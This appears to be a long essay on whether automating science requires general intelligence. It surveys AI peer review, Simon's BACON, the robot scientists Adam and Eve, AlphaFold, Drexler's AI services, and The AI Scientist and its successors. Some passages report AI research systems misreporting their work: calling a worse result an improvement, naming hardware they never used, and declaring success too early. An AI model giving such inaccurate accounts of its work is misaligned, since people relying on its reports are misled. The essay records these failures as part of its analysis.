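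Agreement with human reviewers would be a poor test of an AI reviewer, because human reviewers often disagree with each other. Kim and colleagues recount that in 2014 and 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that, in a test, AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the program had written. The evaluators wondered whether an AI reviewer should imitate people or offer something more systematic.

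Peer review would also serve fewer purposes if machines wrote the papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) opposes AI-written reviews for now, partly because acceptance at a top conference can change someone's career. Machines don't have careers, so a reviewer of their papers would only have to judge the science correctly.

Reviewing does not seem to be one indivisible ability. The AAAI system assessed a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised its own draft. It caught 64% of 783 planted errors, while the same kind of model given a single instruction caught 43%. People who think science is a bounded set of skills would expect such a division to help, though a general language model did the work at every stage. Skill at reviewing also does not seem to produce skill at research. Kirgis and colleagues'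 agents had a fairly perceptive AI reviewer but still could not produce an acceptable paper.

### Science as a practice of criticism

Many philosophers regard communication as part of what makes a result scientific, whereas the table above treats it as something scientists do alongside discovery. Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that researchers cannot easily see their own background assumptions, so objectivity has to come from a community that criticises them. Such a community needs recognised places for criticism, shared standards, members who respond to objections, and no one whose authority settles the matter. Peer review is one of those places, and *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) defines it as a distributed procedure in which several independent experts evaluate each submission.

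Longino's argument shows that science needs critics, but not necessarily human ones. Liu and colleagues imagine a research community made up of AI scientists. Its members would have to be independent enough to notice one another's mistakes, but current models are not very independent. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in about 21% of the pairs they compared, compared with about 3% for two humans. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that the humans had criticised, but only 46% of the humans' specific criticisms.

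Litvak, on the other hand, was struck by how differently the models behaved, and pooling them did raise the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. But if the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven they missed were all of the same kind. Errors that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for others, so human reviewers would also miss some of the same errors. Still, a hundred copies of one model would make a weak scientific community, however good each copy was. A community of machines would need members with different training, but this wouldn't require any one member to be more general.

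On a stricter view, a result counts as science only once it has convinced other people. Convincing experts can mean answering any objection they raise, which begins to resemble the open-ended conversation of the Turing test. Often, though, the evidence is mainly what convinces them. Bell and Hewish did not need to argue skillfully for pulsars, because other astronomers could observe the sources with their own telescopes. Argument matters more when few people can repeat the observation or when experts disagree about what the result means.

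It may also become harder to give people results they can understand. Litvak suggests that diabetes, which doctors now diagnose largely from blood-test thresholds, might be better represented by some 90 numbers drawn from dozens of measurements. Nobody could hold that many numbers in mind, so a doctor would have to trust whoever had checked the representation.

If people must be convinced of every result, their time also becomes a bottleneck. The blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) cites reports that submissions to one round of reviewing at ACL, a conference on language technology, rose from about 10,000 to over 17,000. The journal TMLR used to take about 60 days to receive 500 papers and now receives that many in 19. There are not enough reviewers to read them all carefully. A rule that only people can accept a result would prevent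 even a machine with every human ability from fully automating science, so it is not evidence about which abilities research takes.

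## Scientific discovery as search through a defined space

According to the oldest version of the view that science is a bounded set of skills, making discoveries requires little breadth, conversation or learning. Herbert Simon, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who helped found AI research in the 1950s, held that scientists make discoveries in much the same way that people solve puzzles, by searching a space of possible answers and using rules of thumb to decide where to look next. The space might be the moves open to a chess player or the formulas that one can build from two measured quantities. If Simon was right, a program with a suitable space and good rules could make discoveries without any other abilities.

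### Whether discovery has a logic

Simon was arguing against Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute bold guesses. Popper thought there was a logic for testing ideas but not for coming up with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces this position to the assumption that thinking of an idea is a leap of insight that nobody can regulate. Earlier, leading figures of the Scientific Revolution had claimed to have step-by-step methods for generating new truths, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998).

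Popper's position does not rule out a machine that makes discoveries, since a program could guess at random and test each guess, but in most fields it would never finish. Simon needed rules that make success more likely without guaranteeing it, and he argued in "Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?" (1973) that such rules exist. His evidence at that stage was modest, consisting of programs that found patterns in short strings of symbols. For example, such a program can work out that ABMCDMEFM continues with GHM by checking which letters repeat and which follow the alphabet.

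Simon had more evidence by 1987, when he published the book *Scientific Discovery* with Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987) summarises the book's case that the group's programs started from essentially the same initial conditions as the historical scientists and made the same discoveries. He concluded that discovery needs no separate theory, and that words like "judgment", "creativity" and "genius" are either dispensable or refer to something quite ordinary. He held that insight is just recognition, as when a doctor recognises a rash. On this account, the research judgment in the four-premise argument is not an extra ability that a machine might lack.

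*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) also distinguishes strong methods from weak ones. An expert recognises a familiar kind of problem and applies a method made for it, such as the quadratic formula. A novice has no such method and has to try things, see whether they help and go back when they don't. These weak methods are slow but work on almost any problem, because they assume little about it. Scientists in unexplored territory have no strong methods, so routine science resembles expert problem solving and revolutionary science resembles a beginner's. Simon and colleagues call this ironic. It also reverses the usual expectation about machines, because the most original research would then depend least on accumulated knowledge.

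### How BACON finds Kepler's third law

Langley's program BACON, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, looks for laws in tables of measurements. For simple tables it needs only three rules:

1. If a quantity has the same value in every row, report that as a law.
2. If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
3. If one rises while the other falls, multiply them.

The program puts the results of a division or multiplication in a new column and treats that column like any other. For example, three planets at distances 1, 4 and 9 from their sun might take 1, 8 and 27 units of time to orbit it.

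| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the Sun, D, and its period, P, rise together, so BACON divides D by P. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P, which rises with D. Because D/P falls as D²/P rises, BACON multiplies these two terms, and the product, D³/P², is 1 for every planet. This is Kepler's third law, that the cube of a planet's distance is proportional to the square of its period.

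BACON built three formulas to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to its orbital period (P). A program that tried every product of powers of D and P, with whole-number exponents from −3 to 3, would have 48 to check (7 × 7, minus the case where both exponents are zero). A computer can do that easily, but four variables would give 2,400. BACON handles four variables by changing one at a time. With a gas, it first holds the amount and temperature fixed and finds that pressure times volume is constant. It then varies the temperature and finds that *pV*/*T* is constant. Finally, it varies the amount and reaches the ideal gas law, *pV*/*nT* = 8.32.

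A later version, BACON.4, could also introduce quantities that don't appear in the measurements. In one experiment, pairs of blocks joined by a spring pull on each other, and the program is given only each block's acceleration. The ratio of the accelerations is always 1.2 for blocks A and B, and always 0.8 for A and C. BACON.4 assigns the number 1.2 to B and 0.8 to C, which correctly predicts a ratio of 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, for B and C. The program has in effect introduced mass, so describing five blocks takes five numbers instead of a separate constant for each of the 25 ordered pairs.

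In *Normative systems of discovery and logic of search*, Zytkow and Simon (1988) argue that in systems such as BACON, the steps of discovery also justify the results, so having an idea is not separate from justifying it. For example, when BACON finds that D³/P² is the same for every planet, the check that produces the law is also the evidence for it.

Few historians would say that Kepler worked like this. Stephen Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990), argued that Simon's claims about how discovery happens lack evidence and ignore its social side. Albrecht Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, compared BACON's claims with the histories of Kepler's third law and the law of refraction. In a later Dutch article, he cited BACON's limitations as a reason to expect less of neural networks that search for laws. These objections matter more to the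 psychology of science than to its automation, where the question is whether a machine could have found the law from the information Kepler had.

### Adam, Eve and AlphaFold

BACON worked on laws that people already knew. Ross King's robot scientist Adam went further by searching for something unknown about baker's yeast and collecting the data itself. Some of the chemical reactions in yeast need an enzyme whose gene nobody had identified. Each of Adam's hypotheses had the form "gene G codes for enzyme E". With 13 such enzymes and about 6,000 yeast genes, there are some 78,000 possible hypotheses.

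Adam narrowed down the hypotheses by looking for yeast genes that resembled genes for the same enzyme in other organisms, much as the molecular biologists in Dunbar's study did. It then chose experiments that would separate the remaining hypotheses, and its robots grew strains of yeast that each lacked one gene. If a strain without gene G grew differently from ordinary yeast under the right conditions, Adam raised the probability of the hypothesis about G. In 2009 King's team reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses and that the results supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through such cycles.

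Adam's designers fixed in advance the organism, a logical model of its metabolism, the form of every hypothesis and the kind of experiment. If a reaction had needed no enzyme, that answer would presumably have been outside the space Adam could search.

Eve, its successor, looked for drugs. It tested some of the compounds in a library, used the results to predict which others were likely to work, tested those and repeated the cycle. Its best-known finding, from 2015, is that TNP-470, which researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme in one of the parasites that cause malaria. People chose the enzyme, stocked the library and designed the test. King describes Eve as searching through chemical possibilities more than reasoning about rival hypotheses, and considers it the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories.

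AlphaFold is the most impressive bounded system, and its search space is far too big to explore by trial. A chain of *N* amino acids can fold into roughly 8^*N* shapes. A short protein with 100 amino acids has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible shapes, more than the atoms in the observable universe. AlphaFold2 learned from measured protein structures and related sequences to go almost directly to the right region of that space. According to Battleday and Gershman, it cut the average error from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, which made its predictions precise enough for biologists to use. Its makers later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

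AlphaFold2 is good evidence that a machine can solve a major scientific problem without general intelligence, but it took earlier research to get the problem into such a convenient form. AlphaFold2 could predict shapes from sequences only because, for most proteins, the sequence determines the shape. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen established this with experiments on ribonuclease, a protein held in shape by four chemical bonds. Its eight bonding sites can pair up in 105 ways. When Anfinsen and his colleagues broke the bonds and let them re-form in a strong solution of urea, they got a useless mixture of arrangements. When they put the mixture into conditions like those in a cell, it turned back into the working protein. Only the sequence could have determined which bonds formed. If the shape had depended on something else, there would have been no single right answer for a network to learn.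 AlphaFold2 still does less well where the sequence gives fewer clues, as with antibodies, and at predicting the effect of a new mutation.

King thinks that science suits machines partly because its problems are restricted in scope. Early AI programs could not tell which knowledge was relevant, but a system working on one scientific problem mainly needs the immediate scientific context and can ignore "vegetables, politics and every other aspect of the world". This is nearly the opposite of Fodor's claim that any fact may bear on any hypothesis. King's view fits Adam well, though somebody had already decided what the immediate context was. A few years after Adam's results, King was more reserved about the system. He told Communications of the ACM that it "knows far more facts than any human" but had no deep understanding of biology, which he thought a scientist needs in order to use concepts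 in new ways.

In a letter the magazine quotes, the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams doubted that such machines could go beyond routine science: "we see no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution". Thomas Kuhn distinguished "normal" science, which works within an accepted framework, from revolutions that replace the framework. Simon offered a mechanism, weak methods, but they still need a space to search, and a revolution usually changes that space.

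### Variables made to order

The philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made this objection in detail in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992). They argue that much of thinking consists in making sense of a mass of data at an abstract level, and that programs like BACON skip this step because people write the representation for them. In a passage reproduced in Joshua Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, they write that BACON "works only in a world of hand-picked, pre-structured data" and accuse its creators of hindsight. Kepler could have looked at many kinds of data and interpreted them in many ways. He spent years trying to fit the five regular solids between the planets' orbits and to match the planets' speeds to musical intervals.

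Some of the ways people simplify a problem for a program weaken Simon's claim more than others. Leaving out irrelevant columns weakens it least. A table with ten columns instead of two has 45 pairs of columns to compare, which slows BACON down but doesn't stop it.

Clean data help more. For the Kepler example, Simon and colleagues used figures for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn that, they say, Kepler "might have" gathered. D³/P² is the same for five of the six to within one part in 100,000, a much closer agreement than any measurements from Kepler's time would give. The distances look as though somebody calculated them from the law. BACON.4 could ignore a little noise, but it could not handle large irregularities or withdraw a law after generalising too far.

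The choice of quantities matters most. BACON's first column is distance from the Sun. An astronomer who believed that everything circles the Earth would have had no reason to make that column and no good way of filling it in. The decisive idea had come from Copernicus, some 75 years before Kepler's law. In the experiment on the refraction of light, BACON.4 received the sines of the angles instead of the angles. The law is a constant ratio of sines, so the program finds it at once, but its rules for multiplying and dividing would not have found it from the angles alone. Susan Epstein, in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, writes that with the right representation, discovery becomes "nearly effortless".

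More recent programs have the same advantage. *AI Feynman* (2020), by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, recovers physical formulas from tables of numbers. To find Newton's law of gravity, it works from the force between two objects, their masses, their positions and Newton's gravitational constant, all labelled with physical units. Battleday and Gershman point out that Newton had to come up with the constant, and with the idea that nothing else mattered. They also note that nobody has built a program that reproduces James Clerk Maxwell's discovery of the electromagnetic field. Maxwell arrived at it through an imagined mechanism that would not appear in a table of measurements. He pictured a medium full of spinning vortices, saw that neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, and added small idle wheels between them, as engineers do with gears. The movement of the wheels gave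 him a way to represent electric current.

Chalmers and colleagues reject the idea that a separate "representation module" could prepare the representation and hand it to a program like BACON. They argue that nobody can separate perception from the rest of thinking, even in principle, because how people see a situation depends on what they are trying to do with it. If that also holds for machines, preparing the representation could not be one more bounded skill, which would undermine the bounded view. But their evidence is about human minds, and AlphaFold shows that a machine can do a scientist's job in a way that no human mind does.

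### What the school of Simon replied

Simon had conceded part of this five years earlier. He wrote that before scientists can fit a formula to data, they must have data that look as though some smooth formula produced them. He answered that they find such data by searching too. Besides hypotheses and experiments, they search for problems, phenomena, instruments and representations, using the same general processes. Schunn and Klahr's *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* later turned a similar idea into a theory. It added searches for ways of representing data and for general kinds of experiment to the searches for hypotheses and experiments that psychologists already recognised.

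Simon's evidence for this wider claim came from memories of his own work. One case concerned how often words occur in a book. About half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. Simon found that the fraction occurring *i* times is 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). A program like BACON could find that formula. To explain it, he imagined the words as water in a series of pools, where each pool keeps its level because water flows in from the pool before it as fast as it flows out to the next. A word moves down one pool each time it is used again. From this picture he worked out that the chance of using a word next is proportional to how often the writer has already used it.

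The pools are the representation, and Simon admitted that he had "not accounted at all" for where they came from. He admitted the same about another of his discoveries, which had depended on picturing heat spreading through the rooms of a building. His theory therefore doesn't explain where representations come from. His critics later attacked this gap, though he thought further research would fill it.

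Herbert Simon and Deepak Kulkarni built KEKADA, a program that imitated Hans Krebs's research on how the body makes urea. When an experiment gives a result it didn't expect, KEKADA designs further experiments to find out why. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (1990) reports that KEKADA could carry out a complex series of experiments, but also explains why, as it stood, it "would not be a good experimental scientist". Will Bridewell and Pat Langley write in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (2010) that programs that look for descriptive laws need little knowledge of the field, while programs that build explanations need a lot. Their own program relies on a supply of candidate processes, so people had to supply more knowledge when these programs moved from describing to explaining.

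Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) reply more directly in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They agree that building a representation and using it affect each other, but deny that this makes them inseparable, because a machine can alternate between the two in small steps. They describe a program called PHINEAS that works this way. In one example, it starts with a description of a hot brick in cold water, whose temperatures move towards each other. PHINEAS has no theory of heat, so it cannot explain the change. It searches its memory for something that behaved similarly and finds liquid flowing between two containers until the pressures are equal. It then matches temperature to pressure and proposes a new process, which it labels PROCESS-1 and a person would call heat flow.

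PHINEAS used several separate modules to produce a new concept that nobody had listed for it, an approach that Chalmers and colleagues said could not work. But someone had described the brick's behaviour in terms of temperatures, and the liquid was already in the program's memory. Copycat, which one of those critics, Hofstadter, developed with Melanie Mitchell, has a similar problem, because it builds its own representations but only of short strings of letters.

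Other researchers have tried to start from rawer material than a description. Hod Lipson's program Eureqa derived equations of motion from measurements of a swinging double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). In 2022 he and his colleagues gave a neural network only video of such a pendulum and used it to estimate how many variables are needed to predict the next frames. The estimate was about 4.7, while physicists use four, an angle and a speed for each arm. The network also produced its own variables, which worked but were hard for people to interpret. This work addresses the complaint that people always choose the variables, but it does less to address the complaint about Copernicus, because people had already chosen to film the pendulum.

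### Who defines the space

A defined space is useful only if it is small or orderly enough to search and comes with a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. In a trivial sense, every scientific question has a space that could be defined beforehand. For example, any hypothesis that fits into 1,000 characters is in the set of all 1,000-character strings. With a 30-character alphabet, that set has about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ members, and defining it doesn't help anyone find the right hypothesis.

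Many parts of science have defined spaces to search, including the functions of genes, the effects of compounds on a chosen enzyme, the shapes of proteins, the formulas that relate known quantities and, in mathematics, the formal proofs of a stated theorem. In an older example from Simon and colleagues, the astronomers who predicted Neptune knew they were looking for an unseen body whose pull would explain the irregular orbits of other planets. They contrast these astronomers with Darwin, who had no more definite goal than bringing order to a confusing mass of facts about species and fossils. They also ask how anyone could have stated "the problem of combustion" just before Lavoisier solved it.

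Nobody has measured how much of science has a well-defined search space, and such a figure would be hard to interpret. Simon and colleagues remark that once people can solve a kind of problem systematically, they stop calling it basic science and call it development. If so, the share of "science" with a well-defined space will always look small.

In the cases here, people always defined the search space, and doing so was research in its own right. Copernicus supplied the planetary distances used in Kepler's law, Anfinsen showed that predicting a protein's structure had a single right answer, and King's team decided what form a hypothesis about yeast could take. But people rarely define new spaces. Biologists worked for decades on the problem Anfinsen had made well defined before AlphaFold2 solved it, and most scientists spend their careers in spaces that others laid out. When Simon needed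 a representation, he chose an existing one, such as a matrix, a set of probabilities or, for his theory of thinking, a computer program. Choosing among existing representations is itself a search that a machine could plausibly do, and a language model can now read a problem in ordinary words and suggest which quantities to measure, without anyone writing out the space for it.

King lists among the unresolved challenges how a machine can change its own language of representation and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. A machine that could not do this might still replace the average scientist, who never does it either, but not the few who define new search spaces. It is uncertain whether defining them takes general intelligence. PHINEAS invented a small concept with very little intelligence, but Maxwell needed to know about machinery to think of the idle wheels, and nobody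 would have listed gears among the knowledge needed for a theory of electricity.

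## Dividing research among many specialised systems

Few scientists define a new space to search, and a field can manage if one member in a hundred does. Machines could divide research similarly, with separate systems for reading the literature, designing experiments, running them and checking the results, and perhaps another for setting up new problems. Each system would be bounded and would not need general intelligence.

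### Drexler's AI services

Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest version of this idea, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Examples include translating a document and choosing the settings for a neural network. In a talk with the same title as the report, Drexler said that services do what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

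He treats research and development as a bundle of such tasks, and argues in three steps that machines can take over all of AI research:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that machines do not yet do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate those parts bit by bit too.

Drexler presents the first step as a hypothesis, and most of the argument depends on it. If some research task does take general intelligence, automating research bit by bit would eventually mean building a machine that has it. The three steps therefore can't show that bounded systems are enough. Automated search in 2019 also needed people to define the search space, and Drexler expected new spaces to depend on human insight for some time.

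A fixed set of services would fail at any task nobody had foreseen, so Drexler includes a service that develops new services. Among other things, it interprets a request, asks for clarification, suggests a design, builds and tests the new system, and upgrades it after use. He pictures the services as tiles on a surface where similar tasks lie close together. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap marks a service that nobody has developed yet. Suppose a laboratory has services for purifying liquids and powders, and somebody brings in a gel. The system would try the nearest service and, if that failed, have a new one built. The service that develops services is a very large tile, but its clients have to specify the task more fully and wait longer for a first result than clients of an existing service.

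### Whether a complete collection is generally intelligent

In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote that the C in CAIS (comprehensive AI services) "does the work of" the G in AGI. He meant that a collection of services could cover every task without any one of them being general. On the same slide, he equated automated service development with general intelligence, which his report defines as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities.

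Drexler would be inclined to say that general AI had arrived if a coordinated pool of AI resources could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss AI tasks in conversation, design and implement spacecraft, and automate the development of its successors. Much of that list is research, so on his usage fully automating science comes close to being AI-complete, though the general intelligence would belong to the pool. He thinks an "AGI agent", a single system that has all the abilities and pursues its own goals, is unnecessary.

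The development service matters most here because without it, a collection of specialised systems might do all of today's science but would fall behind as soon as research produced a new kind of task. With the service, the collection could keep up, but it is hard to see what would confine it to science. A service that can work out what a chemist wants from a new instrument could presumably work out what an accountant wants from a new spreadsheet. Someone who thinks science is bounded can reply that the service might succeed only where a test shows whether its product works, as experiments often do. That limit would exclude much of human life, but also some of science.

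### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, agreed with part of Drexler's picture in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. He expected services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. He suggested that a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do.

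Ngo doubted that services could easily work together on many complex tasks, because he thought such tasks are hard to divide into parts. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on wide background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

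Diagnosing a failed experiment, as the chemists working with Google and Molecule.one's system had to do, can be just as hard to divide. If separate services handled planning, execution and analysis, the design could look sound, the robots could carry it out correctly, and the analysis could correctly find almost no product. Somebody would have to consider all three together to find the cause.

Ngo also thought that combining services for a new task would take a broad understanding of the world, so the system that combined them would itself be rather general. He guessed that Drexler would divide that system into bounded services too. They would then disagree about how well the divided system could compete with a unified one.

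Ngo's last objection is that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build one system that has them, especially if it can learn new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining. Ngo claimed that modules with roles chosen by people would perform worse than whatever structure emerges from training, though he did not rule out a general AI made of modules. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote a separate summary of Drexler's report, and Ngo broadly agreed with most of Shah's points.

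Drexler's report describes a translation network in which one component passes fragments of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "experts". The experts specialised on their own during training, so a system that looks like a single unit may contain many specialised parts. But these experts are not services in Drexler's sense, because nobody gave them known tasks.

Language models later provided evidence for Ngo's point about shared faculties. Drexler had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, but in 2023 he acknowledged that a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this considerably weakened, but did not refute, his argument that a single system with such broad abilities would be too complex. He also pointed out that people still adapt a general model to each job with further training or instructions,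 and that its generality makes it easier to specialise. The many focused services he imagined do exist, but a lot of them now run on the same few models.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

Some people think that no collection of narrow systems could do useful research. The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that research assistants without it will produce nothing useful. If so, automating even a worthwhile part of science would take general intelligence. This is a stronger claim than saying that fully automating science is AI-complete.

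The essay compares general intelligence with Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program. A system that falls even slightly short of this cannot imitate every other computer, but surprisingly little is needed to achieve it. On this view, human thought is universal in a similar way. People understand the world at many levels, and knowing the rules of one level helps little in understanding the next. For example, a market does not behave like a single trader. Because nobody knows what the next level will be like, the essay concludes that a mind that copes with the world must be able to model anything.

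This analogy does not rule out a collection of specialised systems. A Turing machine consists of a control unit with a fixed number of states and a tape that stores symbols. The control unit alone cannot even check whether the brackets match in a formula with arbitrarily deep nesting, and the tape alone does nothing. Together they can run any program. So even if generality is all or nothing, a combination of parts that are each limited could have it.

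The essay also argues that language models are not generally intelligent and that making them larger will not change this. If someone tells a model that a variable with a nonsense name equals −1 and asks for 3 plus that variable, the model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the name. According to the essay, training gave the model a routine for variables, with blanks for the name and the value. The essay claims that models do philosophy and physics in the same way, with far more elaborate routines, and that they cannot make new routines as they work. It adds that models have so many routines that it is hard to find a question none of them fits, and admits that this makes it very difficult to tell from the outside whether a model is generally intelligent.

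Results from 2026 challenge this view. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude did not prove the conjecture, but it proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line. The previous best was about 42%. Human mathematicians condensed the argument, and a computer checked a formal version.

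If language models are not generally intelligent, a system without general intelligence has now done useful research. A defender of the essay could answer that this version of Claude became generally intelligent without anybody noticing, but then the distinction matters less than the essay suggests. Automatic checking also replaces a lot of judgment in mathematics, so the result is better evidence against the essay's claim about research than for Claude being generally intelligent.

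### Inside The AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released The AI Scientist in 2024. Its stages look like a set of services:

1. A language model proposes ideas, scores them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and drops those that a search of published papers suggests are not new.
2. Aider, a coding assistant that itself runs on a language model, edits the code and runs the experiments. It gets up to four further attempts when something breaks, and can revise its plan after each result.
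3. Aider writes the paper section by section from its notes, and the program searches for references.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores the paper by the review guidelines of the NeurIPS conference.

People gave the program starting code for a small working experiment, such as training a language model on Shakespeare, along with one or two sample ideas and a template for the paper. The program then wrote papers on three topics in machine learning for about $10 to $15 each. One topic was diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Its makers ran the same pipeline with four different language models. Accepted papers at NeurIPS average a score of about 6.

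| Model | Ideas | Judged new | Experiments completed | Papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 | 3.82 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 17 | 16 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 42 | 32 | 31 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.1 405b | 51 | 31 | 21 | 21 | 2.30 |

Claude turned 75% of its ideas into papers, while GPT-4o turned only 31% of its ideas into papers. Every run used the same stages, so the difference came from the model. Within a run, one model proposed the ideas, judged whether they were new, wrote the code and drafted the paper. The final reviewer was the same model in every run. The pipeline divides the work among four stages, but one general model provides nearly all the ability.

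*The AI Scientist* openly reports errors made by the program it describes. In the program-written paper that its makers examined most closely, the program reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower values were better. It also named graphics processors that it had not used. The makers compared the program to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it worked.

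Outsiders judged the program more harshly. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites an independent evaluation that found that the program's literature reviews were weak and its experiments often failed. According to *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), readers often judged its output incremental. King agrees and adds that the starting code tightly limited what such a program could find.

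### Its successors

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs no starting code. It writes its own program and explores changes as a branching tree, continuing from the best program at each stage. This version wrote the paper that passed peer review, which its developers had submitted to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference.

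They gave the system the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning, and submitted three manuscripts among the 43 papers under review. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which. One manuscript, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful manuscript, as planned. The main conference accepted 32% of submissions, less than half the workshop's acceptance rate, and the team's researchers thought none of the three manuscripts was good enough for it.

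People also chose the most promising outputs at each stage, checking, for example, that the code did what the idea required. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others and at a higher total cost. But someone would still have had to pick out the three papers, which takes research judgment.

The quality of the papers rose steadily with the release date of the underlying model and with the amount of computing spent on each paper. The system's own automated reviewer judged quality, and it matched conference decisions about as well as human reviewers match one another. However, it was much more lenient, accepting 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes trustworthy automated reviewing of papers as an open problem,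 although its own comparison of research systems on 15 shared proposals uses language models as judges. The trend is still plausible, and it fits the table above, where better papers also came from a better general model.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists more than thirty other systems, including some for clinical research and psychology. They are hard to rank because some start with code and others with a question or a dataset. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) warns against comparing scores without checking what each system was given and what counted as success. *A Survey of AI Scientists* divides research into six stages and finds that most of the fifty or so systems it covers do well at only two or three.

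Gaps in coverage are not the only problem. *ResearchStudio-Idea* summarises a study by Trehan and colleagues of four attempts to have AI write a machine-learning paper on its own. They identified six recurring failures:

- falling back on defaults learned in training
- drifting away from the planned implementation when under pressure to get it running
- losing track of earlier material during long work
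- declaring success too early
- knowing too little about the field
- poor taste in experiments

Most of these failures could happen at any stage. A model may report success too early while running an experiment, analysing the result or writing the paper, so adding a specialist for one stage would not fix the problem.

### One model in every role

Many later systems have more roles than The AI Scientist but still assign them all to copies of one model. *SciAgent* (2025), for example, describes a coordinator that sends each problem to one of three teams, for mathematics olympiads, physics olympiads or general examinations. Each team has separate agents for reasoning, verification and feedback. The agents could run on different language models, but by default they all run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

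*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) tested groups of agents on hard mathematics problems with and without instructions assigning roles such as planner and executor, keeping the agents, their order and their budget the same. With roles, all the agents in a group gave their own final answers in the first round at most 12% of the time. Without roles, this happened at least 85% of the time, mainly because the planner answered the problem instead of planning. The roles therefore made the agents specialise, but they did not improve the group's first answer.

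Evidence from other systems is mixed. According to *Mimosa Framework* (2026), coordination among agents worsens performance on tasks that need one long chain of reasoning, but agents with complementary roles do better under some instructions. It also suggests that fixed rules for passing work between agents are poorly suited to scientific inquiry. *ST-Bench* (2026) notes that developers have tested multi-agent systems for science, including The AI Scientist, only on narrow case studies, and that nobody has measured in a standard way how much coordination contributes.

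Gusev and Bernal Neira got results from a much simpler arrangement. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a topic or field, access to papers and computing tools, and instructions to make useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science where the pair's own earlier tools had not succeeded. The pair have found no major scientific errors in the work they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. In a sixth area, the agents only proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has carried out yet.

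The swarm resembles a department of generalists more than a set of Drexler's services. It counts against the idea that automating research needs a carefully designed division of labour, but it does little to show that bounded systems can do research, because it contained hardly any.

### King's integration problem

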